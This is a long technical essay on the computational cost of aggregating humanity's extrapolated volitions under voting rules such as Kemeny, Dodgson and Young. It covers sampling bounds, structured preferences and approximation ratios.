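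Computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input, and in this shorter form the 120 counts have only about 4,000 binary digits in total. A method that handles people one at a time still takes 8.2 billion steps, and adding one binary digit to each count can double that. So a method that runs in polynomial time when the input lists every person may take exponential time when the input lists counts.

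*High-Multiplicity Election Problems* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2019) examines how often election problems become harder when the input lists each distinct ranking once, with a count of the people who hold it. Problems with polynomial-time methods generally keep them. Under the Borda rule, for example, the computer multiplies each ranking's points by its count instead of adding them person by person. Other methods need more careful changes, but the paper reports no natural problem that stopped being solvable in polynomial time.

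The exception uses an artificial voting rule, invented for the purpose, under which a candidate wins by getting exactly half of all approvals. An organizer who wants a favourite to win by adding other candidates must find ones whose approvals add up to an exact total. If the input lists every person, a computer can check every possible total in polynomial time. If the input instead gives the number of people who cast each ballot, and those numbers have many digits, there are exponentially many possible totals and the problem becomes NP-complete.

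The Kemeny rule was the only natural case found in which the complexity increases. Deciding whether an alternative is a Kemeny winner moves from parallel access to NP up to the class Δ₂ᵖ, where a computer may make polynomially many queries to the imaginary NP oracle, and each query may depend on earlier answers.

The reason is the number of possible scores. If the input lists everyone separately, the number of possible Kemeny scores is polynomial in the input's length, so the computer can query all of them in one batch. If the input instead lists how many people hold each ranking, there can be exponentially many scores, too many for one batch. The computer can still halve the range with each query, but it needs each answer before it can choose the next query.

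Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved that this dependence is inherent in the problem. Their construction starts from logical formulas and uses weights based on powers of two, so that the binary digits of the best score give the smallest solution of a formula. Whether the second digit can be 0 depends on the first digit, and each later digit depends on the ones before it. With only four distinct rankings, the problem returns to the lower class, because there are few possible scores however large the four counts are.

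The practical effect is small. With thirty alternatives, combining seven people's preferences takes at most 12 questions. A population more than a billion times larger raises that limit to 42, though each question is as hard to answer as before.

### Asking only some of the people

Yudkowsky suggests that approximate figures might be enough for a machine to write its own successor. In his example, the machine is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of the population would agree on some proposition. He was thinking of errors in predicting people, but a random sample of correct volitions can support the same kind of statement.

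*Hoeffding's inequality* gives the size of the sample. If a computer picks k people at random, the chance that their level of agreement differs from the population's by a fraction t or more is at most 2e^(−2kt²). For an error of two percentage points and a 1% chance of exceeding it, the calculation is

k = ln(2 / 0.01) / (2 × 0.02²) = 5.298 / 0.0008 ≈ 6,623 people.

To estimate every pair of 1,000 alternatives at once, the computer has to allow for 499,500 chances of a bad estimate. If each has a probability of at most 0.01 / 499,500, then the chance that any of them goes wrong is at most 1%. This gives

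k = ln(2 × 499,500 / 0.01) / 0.0008 ≈ 23,025 people.

The number of pairs is inside the logarithm, so multiplying it by half a million makes the sample only about three and a half times larger. The size of the population isn't in the formula, because if 80% of people agree on something, a randomly chosen person agrees with probability 0.8 whether there are a million people or 8.2 billion.

Precision is more expensive, because halving the error quadruples the sample:

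| Largest error, with 99% confidence | Sample for one share | Sample for all pairs of 1,000 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6,623 | 23,025 |
| 1 point | 26,492 | 92,099 |
| 0.1 point | 2.6 million | 9.2 million |
| 0.01 point | 265 million | 921 million |

By this formula, sampling stops saving work on a single share once the error has to be below about 0.002 points, or 150,000 people.

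If more than 52% of the sample of 23,025 prefer one alternative to another, a majority of the whole population almost certainly does too. A Kemeny ranking of the sample is also close to the best ranking for the whole population. For any ranking, the average number of disagreements per person differs between the sample and the population by at most 2% of the number of pairs, so the sample's best ranking can be worse than the population's best by at most 4% of the number of pairs, per person. Sampling reduces only the work of tallying preferences, and finding the sample's best ranking of 1,000 alternatives is still an NP-hard search.

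To predict a winner, the computer needs only enough precision to tell the winner from the rest. Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, define the *margin of victory* as the smallest number of people whose rankings would have to change for the winner to change. Suppose this is at least a fraction ε of the population, and the prediction may be wrong with probability at most δ. They proved that samples of the following sizes are enough, up to a constant factor:

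| Rule | Sample size |
|---|---|
| Plurality | log(1/δ) / ε² |
| Borda | log(m/δ) / ε² |
| STV | m²(m + log(1/δ)) / ε² |
| Any homogeneous rule | (m!)² log(m!/δ) / ε² |

None of these sample sizes depends on the number of people, and the one for plurality doesn't depend on the number of alternatives either. A rule is *homogeneous* if its winner depends only on the fraction of people who hold each ranking. The Kemeny rule is homogeneous, so a sample can identify a Kemeny winner even though computing that winner is NP-hard. The original Dodgson and Young rules are not homogeneous, because copying every person the same number of times can change the winner.

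The general bound grows very quickly with the number of alternatives, m. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) gives it with an explicit constant, as 9(m!)²/(2ε²) × ln(2m!/δ). For a 5% margin of victory (ε) and a 1% chance of error (δ), the bound is about 460,000 people with three alternatives, 261 million with five, and 11 billion with six, which is more than the world's population.

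The computer doesn't need to know the margin in advance. De, Kar and Sanyal (2026), in *Query-efficient winner prediction in district-based elections*, describe how it can start with a rough estimate and keep halving the permitted error until the gap between the two leaders clearly exceeds that error. They also study elections in which the alternative that wins the most districts wins overall, as if a machine combined volitions country by country. In the worst case, predicting the winner requires asking a fixed fraction of the whole population. But if the margin of victory is at least a fraction ε of the population and the number of alternatives is fixed, a sample of roughly 1/ε² is again enough, apart from logarithmic factors.

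None of these methods work when the result is nearly tied. If a single person's ranking decides the winner, the machine has to read every ranking, as Bhattacharyya and Dey point out. A sample can at least indicate that the result is close. *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) shows how to estimate the margin for rules like Borda from the gap between the two highest scores.

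Near-ties may matter less for Yudkowsky's machine than for an election, since a population that splits almost evenly is not coherent and the machine could take no action. But the same problem arises near any threshold for coherence. If the machine acts only when at least 80% agree, a sample of 23,025 can't be used to reliably distinguish 79.9% agreement from 80.1%.

Sampling can also miss small minorities. A group that makes up one in a million people has 8,200 members worldwide, and a sample of 23,025 people has about a 98% chance of containing none of them. If the group has an unusually strong objection that ought to count, the sample will probably miss it. A 99% chance of including at least one member requires a sample of 4.6 million people.

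A rule that requires unanimity is worse still, because the machine has to check 99% of the population to have a 99% chance of finding a lone dissenter. Checking everyone is only slightly more work, and takes about eight seconds for one pair of alternatives.

If every volition is already in memory, sampling is a convenience. It would save far more if extrapolating each volition took a lot of computation, because the machine could extrapolate the volitions of 23,025 people instead of 8.2 billion. Everyone else's only influence would then be the equal chance they had of being selected.

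### When the volitions are uncertain

Yudkowsky uses the word *spread* for cases where an extrapolated volition is unpredictable, such as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. For such a person, the machine would have a probability distribution over rankings instead of a single ranking.

The pairwise table is still easy to compute if its entries are expected counts. A person who prefers A to B with probability 0.3 adds 0.3 to the entry for A over B. The sum is the correct expected count whether or not different people's uncertain preferences are independent, and computing it takes about as much work as before.

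An option's chance of winning depends on how people's preferences are correlated as well as on expected counts. Suppose everyone prefers A to B with probability 0.6. If there are three people and their preferences are independent, A wins a majority with probability 0.648. With 8.2 billion independent people, A is practically certain to win. But if everyone's preference depends on the same unresolved fact, A wins with probability 0.6 however many people there are. Only independent uncertainties average out in a large population, and extrapolated volitions could easily have shared ones, for example about whether some moral argument holds up.

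Computing an exact probability of winning can be hard even for the plurality rule. Suppose there are 50 alternatives besides X, and 50 people who each have a short list of those alternatives and are equally likely to favour any one on it. One more person certainly favours X. Then X wins or ties for first place only if no other alternative gets two votes, so the 50 people must all favour different alternatives. The probability of this is the number of ways to give each person a different alternative from their own list, divided by the number of ways to give each person any alternative from their list. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting such assignments is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

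This example needs many alternatives. If there are only a few and people's rankings are independent, a computer can track the probability of every possible set of vote totals in polynomial time. Allowing uncertainty can't make the problem easier for the Kemeny rule, because it still includes the case where every ranking is certain. In that case, A's probability of winning is either 0 or 1, and finding out which is the original NP-hard problem.

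Sampling works here too, as long as the rule is fast to compute. The machine draws one ranking for each person from that person's distribution, finds the winner and repeats. By Hoeffding's inequality, after 6,623 runs A's share of the wins is within two percentage points of its true probability of winning, with 99% confidence. For a rule that uses the pairwise table, with ten alternatives and 8.2 billion people, the tallies take about 28 days on one processor or four minutes on ten thousand. If people are uncertain about the same fact, each run must first draw a value for that fact and then draw everyone's rankings accordingly. Estimating very small probabilities takes many more runs, since an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance would usually not appear in 6,623.

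### Does everyone have to agree?

One published result seems to make population size a much greater obstacle. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) considers N agents, human or artificial, who must agree on M tasks. Each task has a quantity to estimate, about which each agent has private information. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, any two agents' estimates for the same task differ by at most ε. Nayebi argues that in some cases they must exchange at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. For 8.2 billion agents, N² alone is about 6.7 × 10¹⁹.

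This bound is about communication, which a machine that already has every volition in memory doesn't need. An aggregation rule can also return an output without people reaching the same opinion. In the hard case Nayebi uses for the proof, each agent has a private number, and the quantity to estimate is the sum of these numbers divided by a constant. A central computer with all 8.2 billion numbers would add them up in about eight seconds.

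Even for separate agents, the N² bound is doubtful. Nayebi works out how much any two agents must communicate and adds this up over all the pairs, but a single message can help many pairs at once. For example, every agent could send a rounded number to one hub, which adds them up and sends the total back to everyone. Keeping the total accurate to within about ε this way takes roughly 2N log₂(N/ε) bits per task, or about 80 gigabytes for 8.2 billion agents and an ε of 0.01. The N² bound can therefore hold only where agents cannot pool their information like this.

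The factor of M also applies to a central machine, which has to do some work for every separate question. There may be too many questions to list when the alternatives are whole policies. Modeling communication might also take a lot of computation earlier, during the extrapolation. Yudkowsky wants volitions to reflect what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", so the machine may have to model many conversations before it has a profile to combine.

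## How much agreement makes the problem easy?

Yudkowsky expects people's extrapolated volitions to be closer together than their present opinions. If so, they might also be easier to combine. Unanimous volitions are easy to combine, and how much disagreement is possible before the problem becomes hard depends on which comparisons people agree about and how their disagreements are arranged.

### More than two thirds on every pair

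The *support* for a majority is the share of all people who belong to it. If the majority on every pair of alternatives has more than two thirds support, the majorities can't form a cycle, and finding the Kemeny ranking takes little more work than the tally.

If every majority contains more than two thirds of the people, majority preferences can't form a cycle of three options. In such a cycle, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each person can belong to at most two of these majorities, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. So with *n* people, the sizes of the three majorities add up to at most 2*n*. If each majority contained more than two thirds of the people, the sizes would add up to more than 2*n*, which is impossible.

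Cycles of more than three alternatives are also impossible, because any such cycle would include three alternatives that form a cycle themselves. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three. The majorities therefore put all the alternatives in one consistent order. This order matches the majority preference on every pair, so every other ranking has more disagreements, and it is the only Kemeny ranking. A computer can find it by counting how many rivals each alternative beats and sorting the alternatives by that count.

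The condition has to hold for every pair. In the seven-person profile, two of the three majorities have five people (71%), but the third has only four, so there is still a cycle. The three majorities add up to 14, the largest total possible when seven people's rankings produce a cycle of three.

Madarasi proved that for any fixed number of people, three or more, the Kemeny rule is NP-hard if the guaranteed support on every pair of alternatives is two thirds or less. Above two thirds, the running time is proportional to nm² for n people and m alternatives. With 100 people, a guarantee of 67 on every pair makes the problem easy, but a guarantee of 66 leaves it NP-hard.

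The construction for 66 starts with a hard three-person profile in which every pair splits two to one. Copying each ranking 32 times gives 96 people, with 64 on the larger side of every pair. Adding two people who share a ranking and two who hold its reverse puts two more people on each side of every pair. Every pair then splits 66 to 34, and the Kemeny rankings are the same as for the original three people. With fewer copies and more people with opposite rankings, every pair can split 60 to 40 or 55 to 45. At 50 to 50 the problem becomes easy again, because every ranking has the same number of disagreements.

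These hard profiles need large groups of people who disagree systematically. If people differ only through independent errors around one shared ranking, much less agreement is enough to make the problem easy. Suppose each person has a 51% chance of ordering any given pair as the shared ranking does. Among 8.2 billion people, the expected number who agree with the ranking on that pair is 82 million above half, while random variation is typically about 45,000. With 1,000 alternatives, the majorities on all 499,500 pairs would almost certainly follow the shared ranking, and sorting would recover it. So even a very incomplete version of the convergence that Yudkowsky hopes for could make the computation easy, as long as the remaining differences were noise and not stable factions with different values.

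### Circles of 99% majorities

A machine might not need agreement on every pair of options if it acted only on strong majorities and ignored the rest. This fits Yudkowsky's wish for more consensus before the machine takes a riskier step. However, strong majorities can also form cycles.

Large majorities can still form a circle. Suppose four equal groups have the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, and DABC. Then 75% of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, 75% prefer C to D, and 75% prefer D to A. With *m* alternatives and *m* equal groups whose rankings are rotated in the same way, each majority in the circle has (m − 1)/m support, because each alternative is directly above the next in every ranking except the one that starts with the next. With 100 alternatives, each of the 100 majorities in the circle has 99% support.

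This doesn't conflict with the two-thirds result, because alternatives on opposite sides of the circle split people evenly.

A person can agree with at most m − 1 of the *m* steps in a circle, so the average support per step is at most (m − 1)/m, and the steps can't all have more support than that. A higher threshold therefore rules out short circles but leaves long ones possible.

| Support for every step | Fewest alternatives in a circle |
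|---|---|
| 60% | 3 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 |

A simple conflict over money produces rotated rankings. Suppose humanity consists of 100 equal groups, and each step takes 99 coins from a different group and gives one coin to each of the others. If people care only about their own group's coins, 99% of them favour each step. After 100 steps, every group has lost 99 coins once and gained one coin 99 times, so it has as many coins as it started with. Better knowledge would end this cycle only if it made people care about something besides their own share.

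Finding such a circle is easy. The computer draws an arrow for each majority above the threshold, then repeatedly removes any alternative that no other remaining alternative points to. If this removes every alternative, there is no circle. Otherwise, each alternative left has an arrow pointing to it from another one left, so following the arrows backwards must eventually return to an alternative already visited, which reveals a circle. With 1,000 alternatives there are at most 499,500 arrows, so this takes a small fraction of a second.

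Deciding what to do with the circle is harder. The machine can't drop the weakest majority, because here they are all equally strong. Dropping as few majorities as possible is, in general, the feedback arc set problem again. Yudkowsky's answer is that the machine leaves the alternatives in a circle unranked against each other, which takes almost no computation. But the world still has to be in some state. If the current distribution of coins is one of the hundred, the machine does nothing even though 8.1 billion of 8.2 billion people prefer the same specific alternative to it.

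### Disagreement along a line

People can also disagree a great deal without making the rule hard to compute, if their disagreement has the right structure. Suppose the alternatives are different shares of the Earth's land to leave wild. Each person has a favourite share and, of any two shares on the same side of it, prefers the one closer to it. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. Two people with these preferences can still disagree about every pair of shares, if one wants as much wild land as possible and the other wants as little as possible.

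With an odd number of people, the median favourite share beats every other share in a head-to-head majority vote. If people are lined up by their favourite shares and the person in the middle favours 30%, then that person and everyone whose favourite is smaller prefer 30% to any larger share. Together they are more than half. The same argument works against any smaller share.

Once the 30% option is removed, everyone's preferences over the remaining shares are still single-peaked, so one of those shares beats each of the others by majority vote. Repeating this gives a complete majority order without cycles. As *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) explains, any such order is the unique Kemeny ranking.

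*Bypassing Combinatorial Protections* (Brandt, Brill and colleagues, 2015) proves that winners under the Kemeny, Young and Dodgson rules can be found in polynomial time when preferences are single-peaked. The paper also covers even numbers of people, where the two people in the middle may have different favourites. For these preferences, changing at most two people's rankings is always enough to find the lowest Dodgson score.

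Nobody has to supply the line in advance, because a computer can find one in polynomial time if it exists. A line fits when, for any three alternatives, nobody ranks the middle one last of the three. In the seven-person profile, A, B and C are each last for somebody, so no line fits.

This is a strict requirement. On a given line of ten alternatives, only 512 of the 3.6 million possible rankings are single-peaked. Such a ranking must put one end of the line last, one end of what remains next to last, and so on, which makes nine choices with two options each. If even one of 8.2 billion people has any other ranking, the condition fails. One such person may not affect the majorities, but a large group can.

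Another kind of structure orders the people instead of the alternatives. In a *single-crossing* profile, people can be ordered so that, for each pair of alternatives, everyone who prefers the first is on one side and everyone who prefers the second is on the other. With an odd number of people, the middle person's ranking agrees with every majority, so it is the Kemeny ranking. But *Voting in Two-Crossing Elections* (2022) considers profiles where the preference on each pair can switch twice along the order instead of once. Any pattern of margins is then possible, as long as they are all even or all odd, and the Kemeny and Slater rules are NP-hard again.

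Two dimensions have much the same effect as a second crossing. In a two-dimensional model, people and alternatives are points on a map, and everyone prefers alternatives that are closer to them. The two axes might be how much wild land to keep and how equally to share wealth. If three alternatives form a triangle, people at some points rank them A, B, C, others B, C, A and others C, A, B, so a cycle is possible. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* reports that Escoffier and colleagues proved the Kemeny rule NP-hard in two or more dimensions. Points in the plane can be placed to produce any pattern of margins that are all even or all odd, so the map excludes none of the hard cases.

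Even recognizing whether a profile fits a two-dimensional map is computationally hard, though *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (2025) develops methods for real profiles. Requiring the collective ranking to also belong to some point on the map makes the two-dimensional problem easier. *Computing Kemeny Rankings* proves that the best such ranking has at most twice as many disagreements as the true Kemeny ranking. In its experiments, the two rankings were the same for most small profiles.

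Even when everyone agrees on the best alternative, the rest of the ranking can be hard to compute. If we add to any hard profile an alternative that everyone ranks first, choosing a winner becomes trivial, but the Kemeny ranking of the others is exactly as hard to find as before. The agreement therefore doesn't make the computation easier for a machine that also needs its fallback options in order.

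### Rankings that are almost the same

If the volitions converge, people's rankings may be similar overall without meeting any of these exact conditions. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* for some feature of the input if some method's running time grows steeply only with that feature, and polynomially with everything else. Finding a Kemeny ranking is fixed-parameter tractable for the number of alternatives, because the dynamic programming method's running time grows steeply only with that number. The hope is to find a method whose running time grows steeply only with the amount of disagreement instead.

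For a population of billions, the average distance between people's rankings is a more promising measure of disagreement than the total or the maximum, because one person hardly affects it. The total number of disagreements is useless at this scale because it grows with the number of people, and the largest distance between any two rankings is useless because a single contrarian can push it to its maximum. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of alternatives they order differently, or equivalently the fewest swaps of adjacent alternatives that turn one into the other.

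Betzler, Fellows and colleagues, in *Computing Kemeny Rankings, Parameterized by the Average KT-Distance*, gave a method whose running time grows as 16ᵈ, where *d* is the average distance between two people's rankings, rounded up. It relies on the fact that a Kemeny ranking always puts each alternative fewer than *d* places from its average position in people's rankings. The reasoning is as follows:

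- At least one person's own ranking has fewer than d × n disagreements with everyone's rankings in total, so a Kemeny ranking does too.
- Putting an alternative some number of places away from where a person put it creates at least that many disagreements with that person.
- If an alternative were *d* or more places from its average position, these disagreements would therefore add up to at least d × n, which is too many.

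At most 4d alternatives could fill any one position, where d is the average distance. The method fills the ranking from the top down and tracks which of these alternatives it has already placed. At each position, there are at most 2⁴ᵈ, or 16ᵈ, possible sets of placed alternatives. That limit is about a million sets when d is 5 and about a trillion when d is 10.

These are very small distances. Among 1,000 alternatives, two people who disagree on only 1% of the pairs are about 5,000 swaps apart. The theorem then guarantees only that each alternative is less than 5,000 places from its average position, which rules out nothing in a list of 1,000. That leaves all 1,000 alternatives as candidates for every position and about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets to consider, as in the ordinary method. People would have to agree on 99.998% of the pairs for the theorem to guarantee a limit of a trillion sets per position.

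*Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation and Betweenness* (Karpinski and Schudy, 2010) gives a later method whose running time grows much more slowly, with an exponent proportional to the square root of the average distance between the Kemeny ranking and people's own rankings. The method starts from a ranking that is quick to compute and works out how far each alternative could be from its best position. The proof allows up to 12√(2C) + 1 competitors for a position, where *C* is the average distance from people's rankings to the starting one. If people are 5,000 swaps apart on average, *C* must be at least about 2,500, because two people within 2,500 swaps of the same ranking can't be more than 5,000 apart. That still allows about 850 competitors for a position, and 2⁸⁵⁰ sets of them.

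The constants in such a proof are loose upper estimates, and actual running times can be much shorter. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010) tested several such methods on random and real-world rankings and found them useful in practice. Betzler, Guo and colleagues showed that a profile can also be shrunk before computing the consensus ranking if its rankings are similar enough on average. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) discusses reductions based on three-quarters majorities.

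At an average distance of 5,000 swaps, the difficulty of a profile depends on where the disagreements are. If they are spread evenly over all 499,500 pairs, each majority has about 99.5% support, and sorting finds the Kemeny ranking at once. Alternatively, everyone might agree about 850 of the alternatives and where they belong, but split two to one on every pair of the other 150. Two people chosen at random would then disagree on about four ninths of the 11,175 contested pairs, which is again about 5,000 swaps. The 150 contested alternatives could form one of the hard profiles that Madarasi and Peters construct. The ordinary method would then have to process 2¹⁵⁰ (about 1.4 × 10⁴⁵) sets, even though two people chosen at random agree on about 99% of all pairs.

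### Would idealized preferences fit?

Nobody has a profile of extrapolated volitions to test, so the evidence comes from ordinary preferences. Brandt and colleagues write that votes in American presidential elections, on the US Supreme Court and in a computer science department's hiring decisions often come surprisingly close to single-peaked. They note that some electorates care about several dimensions, and that even a strongly one-dimensional electorate may include a few people who vote on other grounds.

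Elections are weak evidence about volitions, because they usually have a short list of candidates, and parties may have organized themselves along the line that voters then use. Possible futures for humanity differ in liberty, equality, safety, the treatment of animals and much else, and two independent considerations are already enough to lose the guarantee. Extrapolation could also make preferences more or less structured. People who learned more would drop some disagreements that came from factual errors, but they might also notice considerations they had overlooked and weigh them differently from one another.

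The Kemeny rule is easy to compute when preferences agree enough, but mathematics can't settle whether they will. Once a machine has a finished profile and its pairwise table, it can quickly check whether every majority has more than two thirds support, or whether the majorities are free of cycles for some other reason. Its designers would have to decide in advance what it should do if the check failed.

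## How close can a fast method get to the best result?

If the volitions fail that check, the machine could compute a ranking nearly as good as the Kemeny ranking. Computer scientists rate methods for finding such rankings by their *approximation ratio*. A method has ratio 2 if, on every profile, its ranking has at most twice as many disagreements with people's rankings as the best one. Several fast methods have small ratios for the Kemeny rule. The Dodgson rule is harder to approximate, and the Young rule is harder still.

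### Ratios for the Kemeny rule

The simplest method picks one person at random and returns that person's ranking. Suppose Ann's ranking is 10 swaps from the Kemeny ranking and Bob's is 15. Then Ann's is at most 25 swaps from Bob's, because 10 swaps turn hers into the Kemeny ranking and 15 more turn that into his (the triangle inequality). If people's rankings are *d* swaps from the Kemeny ranking on average, the rankings of two people chosen at random are at most 2*d* apart on average, so the method has an expected ratio of at most 2. In the seven-person profile it does better, with an average of about 9.1 disagreements against the best possible 8. The same bound holds when the method lets one of 8.2 billion people decide for everyone, which suggests that a ratio of 2 is a weak guarantee.

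Another method with ratio 2 uses the *footrule* distance, which adds up how many places each alternative moves between two rankings. Each swap moves two alternatives by one place, so the footrule distance is at most twice the number of swaps. Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that it is also never smaller than the number of swaps. The method finds the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance to everyone's rankings. The distance added by putting A third doesn't depend on where the other alternatives go, so a computer can calculate the distance for each alternative in each place, then match alternatives to places to make the total as small as possible. This matching is a standard polynomial-time problem. The resulting ranking has no more disagreements than its footrule total, which is no larger than the Kemeny ranking's footrule total. That total is at most twice the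 Kemeny ranking's number of disagreements. Dwork and colleagues used this method to merge search results.

In *pivot sorting*, the computer picks a random alternative as the pivot, puts the alternatives that a majority prefers to it above it and the rest below, and sorts each group in the same way. In the seven-person profile, pivot B gives the best ranking (A, B, C). Pivot A gives C, A, B and pivot C gives B, C, A, each with 10 disagreements. A pivot separates two alternatives against the majority's preference only if they form a cycle with the pivot, so without cycles the ranking agrees with every majority.

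In *Aggregating Inconsistent Information* (2008), Ailon, Charikar and Newman combined pivot sorting with the lottery by taking the better of the two rankings, which gives an expected ratio of 11/7, or about 1.57. The combination works because the two methods do badly on different profiles. If a share *w* of people are in the minority on some pair, a randomly chosen person disagrees on it with an average share of 2w(1 − w), while every ranking disagrees with at least *w*. The lottery's ratio on that pair is therefore at most 2(1 − w), which is close to 2 when nearly everyone agrees and 1 when people split evenly. Pivot sorting is exact when every majority exceeds two thirds.

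A more elaborate version lowers the ratio to 4/3. It first solves a linear program that allows fractional rankings, in which A might be 0.7 above B and B 0.3 above A. It then places each alternative above or below the pivot at random, using these fractions as the probabilities. With 1,000 alternatives, the program has about 330 million consistency conditions, so this version is much slower than plain pivot sorting.

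The linear program also helps people check how good a ranking is. Every real ranking counts as a fractional one, so the program's minimum total disagreement can't be higher than the Kemeny ranking's. A short proof can show that this minimum is correct. People who couldn't verify that a ranking was the best might therefore still be able to verify that it was within, say, 2% of the best.

Sorting by Borda score is simpler and has ratio 5, as Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra proved. Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, adapt their argument, which in outline is:

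- If people are *d* swaps from the Kemeny ranking on average, the alternatives' places in that ranking differ from their average places in people's rankings by at most 2*d* in total, by the footrule inequality.
- The Borda order sorts alternatives by average place, and no ranking fits the average places better, so its total difference is also at most 2*d*.
- The places in the two rankings therefore differ by at most 4*d* in total, so the rankings disagree on at most 4*d* pairs.
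- Each of those pairs adds at most one disagreement per person, which makes at most d + 4d = 5d.

In 2007 Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy found a method for every ratio above 1. If the best ranking disagrees with a fixed share of all opinions, mistakes on a tiny share of the pairs add little to the total disagreement, and fast methods can keep mistakes that rare. If there is less disagreement, a quick ranking already puts alternatives near their best places, so the method can cut that ranking into pieces and improve them separately. For a ratio of 1 + ε, the running time is polynomial in the number of alternatives but doubly exponential in 1/ε. If it grew as 2^(2^(1/ε)), getting within 25% of the best would multiply the work by about 65,000, and getting within 10% by about 10³⁰⁸. Brandt and colleagues consider the result purely theoretical.

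Phung and Hamel's own results concern rankings that must respect certain fixed orders, such as X above Y, whatever people prefer. Their basic method counts how many rivals each alternative beats, letting the fixed orders override the majorities, and sorts by that count. The method takes about m² steps once the pairwise table is ready and has an approximation ratio of 4. The resulting ranking can still violate some fixed orders, so a further step repairs the violations and then improves short segments of the ranking.

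They also tested related methods without fixed orders, on random profiles with up to 50 alternatives and 21 people. One method, which solves blocks of up to 16 alternatives exactly, found a Kemeny ranking for all 100 profiles with 50 alternatives and 20 people. With five people, it found one for only 26 of 100, probably because fewer people average out less of the noise.

A designer might also want the output to reveal almost nothing about any one person's volition. A method is *differentially private* if changing one person's ranking barely changes the probability of any output. *Improved Differentially Private Algorithms for Rank Aggregation* (2025) gives lower bounds on the error caused by requiring this privacy. Under the strictest definition, the error is at least on the order of m³/n disagreements per person, for a fixed level of privacy. With m = 1,000 alternatives and n = 8.2 billion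 people, that is about 0.12 disagreements out of 499,500 pairs, so the bound is not a serious obstacle for humanity, though it would be for a small committee.

### What a ratio is worth

A random ranking of the alternatives disagrees, on average, with half of all pairwise opinions. In the hard profiles that Peters and Madarasi constructed, opinions on every pair split two to one, so even the best ranking disagrees with at least a third of all opinions. Random ranking therefore has an average ratio of at most 1.5 on those profiles, which is better than the 11/7 that Ailon and colleagues guarantee in general. Even the worst ranking, which is the reverse of the best, has a ratio of at most 2.

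| Opinions the best ranking disagrees with | Ratio of a random ranking | Ratio of the worst ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 1.5 | 2 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 10% | 5 | 9 |
| 1% | 50 | 99 |

A guarantee of 5 is better than shuffling only if the best ranking disagrees with fewer than 10% of opinions, and a guarantee of 4/3 only if it disagrees with fewer than 37.5%. If volitions converge as Yudkowsky hopes, the profile would be near the bottom of the table, where a constant ratio is informative about the ranking as a whole.

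A ranking with close to the fewest possible disagreements can still have the wrong winner. Suppose there are 1,000 alternatives, everyone puts X first, and the best ranking disagrees with the average person on 1% of the pairs, or 4,995. Moving X from first place to last adds 999 disagreements per person, an increase of only 20%. A guarantee of at most 4/3 of the minimum therefore doesn't rule out a ranking that puts everybody's favourite last, although Borda sorting, pivot sorting and the footrule method would all keep X first.

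With less agreement, a fast method can get the winner wrong. Suppose three people rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. A beats each rival by 3 to 2, and the Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, with four disagreements. The Borda scores are 7 for B, 6 for A and 2 for C, so the Borda order is B, A, C, with five disagreements. That is only 25% more than the minimum, but Borda elects B although a majority prefers A to each rival. The Kemeny rule always elects an alternative that beats every rival, so Borda is a poor substitute for anyone who chose the Kemeny rule for that reason. Pivot sorting keeps this property, because it places an alternative that beats every rival above every pivot.

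### The Dodgson and Young rules

No fast method has a constant approximation ratio for the Dodgson rule unless P equals NP. *On the approximability of Dodgson and Young elections* (Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues, 2012) presents two polynomial-time methods with a ratio of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(m − 1), where *m* is the number of alternatives. This ratio grows like the logarithm of *m*, from about 2.8 for ten alternatives to 7.5 for a thousand.

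One of these methods repeatedly moves an alternative, X, up in people's rankings, each time choosing the move that takes the fewest swaps per supporter gained. It counts only supporters gained against rivals where X still needs them. If X needs *r* more supporters in total, the best set of swaps would gain them all, so some available move takes at most 1/*r* of the best score in swaps per supporter. Adding up these fractions as *r* falls gives a sum like the one above. A more careful argument limits the sum to *m* − 1 terms, because one move can gain support against at most *m* − 1 rivals.

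Other methods can't do much better. The same paper proves that guaranteeing a ratio of β ln *m* is NP-hard for some constant β above zero. It also shows that a polynomial-time method with a ratio clearly below half of ln *m* would make every problem in NP solvable in only slightly more than polynomial time.

Approximate scores can also put the alternatives in the wrong order. Brandt and colleagues give an example with true Dodgson scores of 10, 11 and 12. A method with ratio 2 could return 18, 16 and 14, so the worst of the three would have the lowest score and win. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, with m alternatives, it is NP-hard to tell a Dodgson winner from an alternative in roughly the last 6√m places, or the last 600 when there are 10,000 alternatives.

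Dodgson's rule is much easier to approximate in random elections. *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* (2010) tested one approximate rule on 43 million random elections, generated under various assumptions about voters. The approximate rule chose a different winner from Dodgson's rule in only one election.

Under the Young rule, X's standard score is the size of the largest group of people among whom X beats every rival, or 0 if no such group exists. In the seven-person profile, A scores 5, and B and C each score 3. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that even telling a score of 0 from a positive score is NP-hard. This rules out every approximation ratio, because any multiple of 0 is 0.

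The Dodgson rule is easier to approximate than the Young rule because extra upward moves never stop X from beating its rivals, so a method can keep adding moves until X wins. Under the Young rule, adding or removing a single voter can stop X from winning within a group, so an almost correct group may be useless.

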